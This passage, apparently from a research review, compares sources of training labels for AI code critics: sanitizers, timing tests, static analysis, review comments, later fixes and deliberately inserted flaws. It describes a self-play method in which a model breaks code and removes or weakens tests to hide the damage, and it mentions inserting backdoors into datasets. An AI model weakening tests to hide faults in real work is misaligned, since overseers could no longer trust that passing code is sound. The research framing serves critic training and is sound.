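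AddressSanitizer can also miss a flaw when a test runs the faulty code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gives an example from FreeType, which draws text on screens. The program used an out-of-range position, but it had set aside more memory than it needed, so the access still landed in permitted space. In an example from Firefox, one part of the program could change some text while another was reading it. AddressSanitizer reported nothing in either case, but people could identify both flaws by reading the source code alongside the fix. A pipeline shouldn't label code as safe just because AddressSanitizer found nothing.

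### Timing the code

A timing test can catch the slow Faker lookup only if it makes the gap in running time between slow and fast code much larger than the random variation between runs of the same program. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) explains that when a test is short, random delays of tens of milliseconds can be a large fraction of the gap between two correct programs.

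Suppose the old lookup takes 2 milliseconds, the new one takes 20, and random delays can add as much as 30 to a measurement. If the test times a single call to each, the new lookup can easily appear faster. If it makes 1,000 calls in one run, the totals are about 2 seconds and 20 seconds, and the same delay hardly affects the comparison.

This still gives only two running times, and someone has to decide how much slower is too slow. It also requires another version to compare with. The extra time could be justified if the new lookup had to reload the modules because they might have changed. Timing also depends on the input. A program that is fast on 100 records may be far too slow on a million, so a pipeline that tries only small inputs will miss the problem.

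### Scanning without running

Static analysis tools search code for suspicious patterns, so they can find flaws that don't affect any test. They are among the few automatic tools that can detect duplicated or badly organised code. However, their measures may not match what makes code hard to maintain, as Patel, Hou and colleagues found with length and number of branches.

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 static analysers for security. Most covered only a few kinds of weakness, and attackers could rarely exploit the weaknesses the tools found. Developers had usually tested their tools on collections too small to show how well the tools work.

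*SecureCodeRL*, a small pilot study, shows what can happen when such a tool supplies a training reward. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, scored each program by the formula

R = 0.6 × R_func + 0.4 × R_sec,

where R_func measures progress towards passing the tests and R_sec falls when Bandit, a security scanner for Python, finds a problem. They evaluated four versions of a small coding model on 20 problems each. Bandit found nothing in any of the 80 programs, so R_sec was always 1 and added the same 0.4 to every score. A constant can't teach a model to prefer one program to another.

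A clean scan doesn't mean that the programs were secure. One version wrote valid Python for only 3 of its 20 problems, yet all 20 programs counted as clean. The problems also came from programming contests, where a program only reads input and prints an answer, so there was little room for security holes. A scanner might be more useful on web applications, but it would still find only the patterns it was built to detect.

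### Hiding a bug by weakening the tests

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) produced faulty code that passes its visible tests. A model damages a working program, then removes or weakens tests that would reveal the damage. The same model then has to repair the program, using the removed test code as a description of what is wrong.

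The training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repair, by 10.4 percentage points. The same data could also be useful for critics. A critic could see the damaged program and the weakened tests, and learn to object even though those tests pass. Programs would then at least not be labelled clean just because they pass their tests.

However, it wouldn't add new kinds of flaw. The system accepts a bug only if tests that passed on the original program fail on the damaged one. It would reject the slow Faker lookup because no existing test would fail. The full test suite can therefore reveal every hidden bug, so the bias towards observable failures remains.

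### Labels that need no failing run

Code-review comments are the best of these sources for maintainability, but the labels depend heavily on the reviewer. METR's maintainers rejected some human patches that their own projects had already merged. A lack of comments may also mean that the reviewer was in a hurry, not that the code had no flaws.

Another source is pairs of program versions from before and after a developer improved speed or security, like those in Themis. The flaws are real, but the collection includes only those that somebody noticed and fixed. Some changes may also not have improved anything, since few changes intended to increase speed include a measurement. Timing both versions would help to remove pairs that show no speedup.

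Bug fixes made months later, such as those in Foresight-SWE, can be used to label flaws in code that passed every test when it was new. Paina and colleagues note that their own list of later fixes leaves out any bug still unfixed when the search ended. This makes recent code look better than it is, because its bugs have had less time to surface. Anyone who trains a critic this way also has to wait for the fixes, and by then the model that wrote the code may be out of date.

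A dataset's builders can choose which types of flaw to insert, such as 1,000 slow functions, 1,000 missing permission checks and 1,000 backdoors. Apart from contest entries, inserting flaws may be the only practical way to get many examples of sabotage. But inserted flaws can be unlike real mistakes, as with CriticGPT's training bugs. When Wei and colleagues just asked their model to insert bugs, it tended to make trivial changes to a single line, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The model learned more when it had to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project.

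Dong's auditor flagged 90 of 92 programs with inserted defects but only 33 of 110 with natural ones. The two groups came from different programming problems, so the gap may not be due entirely to how the defects arose. The auditor also flagged 11 of the 92 programs before anyone had inserted defects. Still, an auditor's score on inserted defects could be a very poor guide to its performance on natural ones.

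### How each source would label one slow function

The table shows what each source would probably record about the slow Faker lookup.

| Source | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More functional tests | None | The list is always right |
| Property-based testing | None | The usual rules concern results, not time |
| Memory-error detector | None | The function uses memory correctly |
| Controlled timing | Slow | The test calls it many times and compares it with the old version |
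| Static analysis | Probably none | Few tools would have a rule for this particular waste |
| Code-review comments | Possibly slow | A reviewer has to notice and think it worth mentioning |
| Commits that improve speed | Slow, but later | Somebody has to fix it first |
| Later bug fixes | Probably none | Collections such as PROBE exclude changes that only improve speed |
| Inserted flaws | Slow | Somebody made it slow on purpose and recorded the change |

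"None" should mean that the source gives no evidence either way. If a pipeline converts it to "clean", adding four or five such sources would only make the wrong label look better supported.

### Range, realism and reliability

Dataset builders want a wide range of flaws, realistic examples and labels they can trust, but improving one of these often worsens another. AddressSanitizer's labels are reliable partly because it detects only a few types of flaw. Human reviewers can notice almost any type, but they disagree with each other. Flaws inserted on purpose can also be of any type, but they may not be realistic.

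Rare flaws are especially hard to label reliably. Suppose that 150 of 10,000 programs are needlessly slow, and a timing check catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will flag 120 slow programs and 197 sound ones, so only 38% of the flagged programs will actually be slow. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise this to about 86%. A check that seems accurate on a balanced test set can therefore produce a poor training set.

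Combining sources that fail for different reasons can catch a wider range of flaws. Dong tried this on tables of scientific data, half of which had deliberate faults. A rule-based program flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables, and an AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 140 sound ones. The program was better at finding faults such as duplicated rows, while the auditor could detect values that made no physical sense. The same approach may well work for code, with timing and memory tools catching the flaws they can measure and reviewers looking for the rest.

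Examples of clean code need checking too. In a study of reported scientific results, Dong prepared 74 items that were meant to have no faults, and the auditor objected to 12 of them. On a closer look, 8 of those objections were correct because the items contained unintended mistakes. Counting all 12 as false alarms would have understated the auditor's accuracy.
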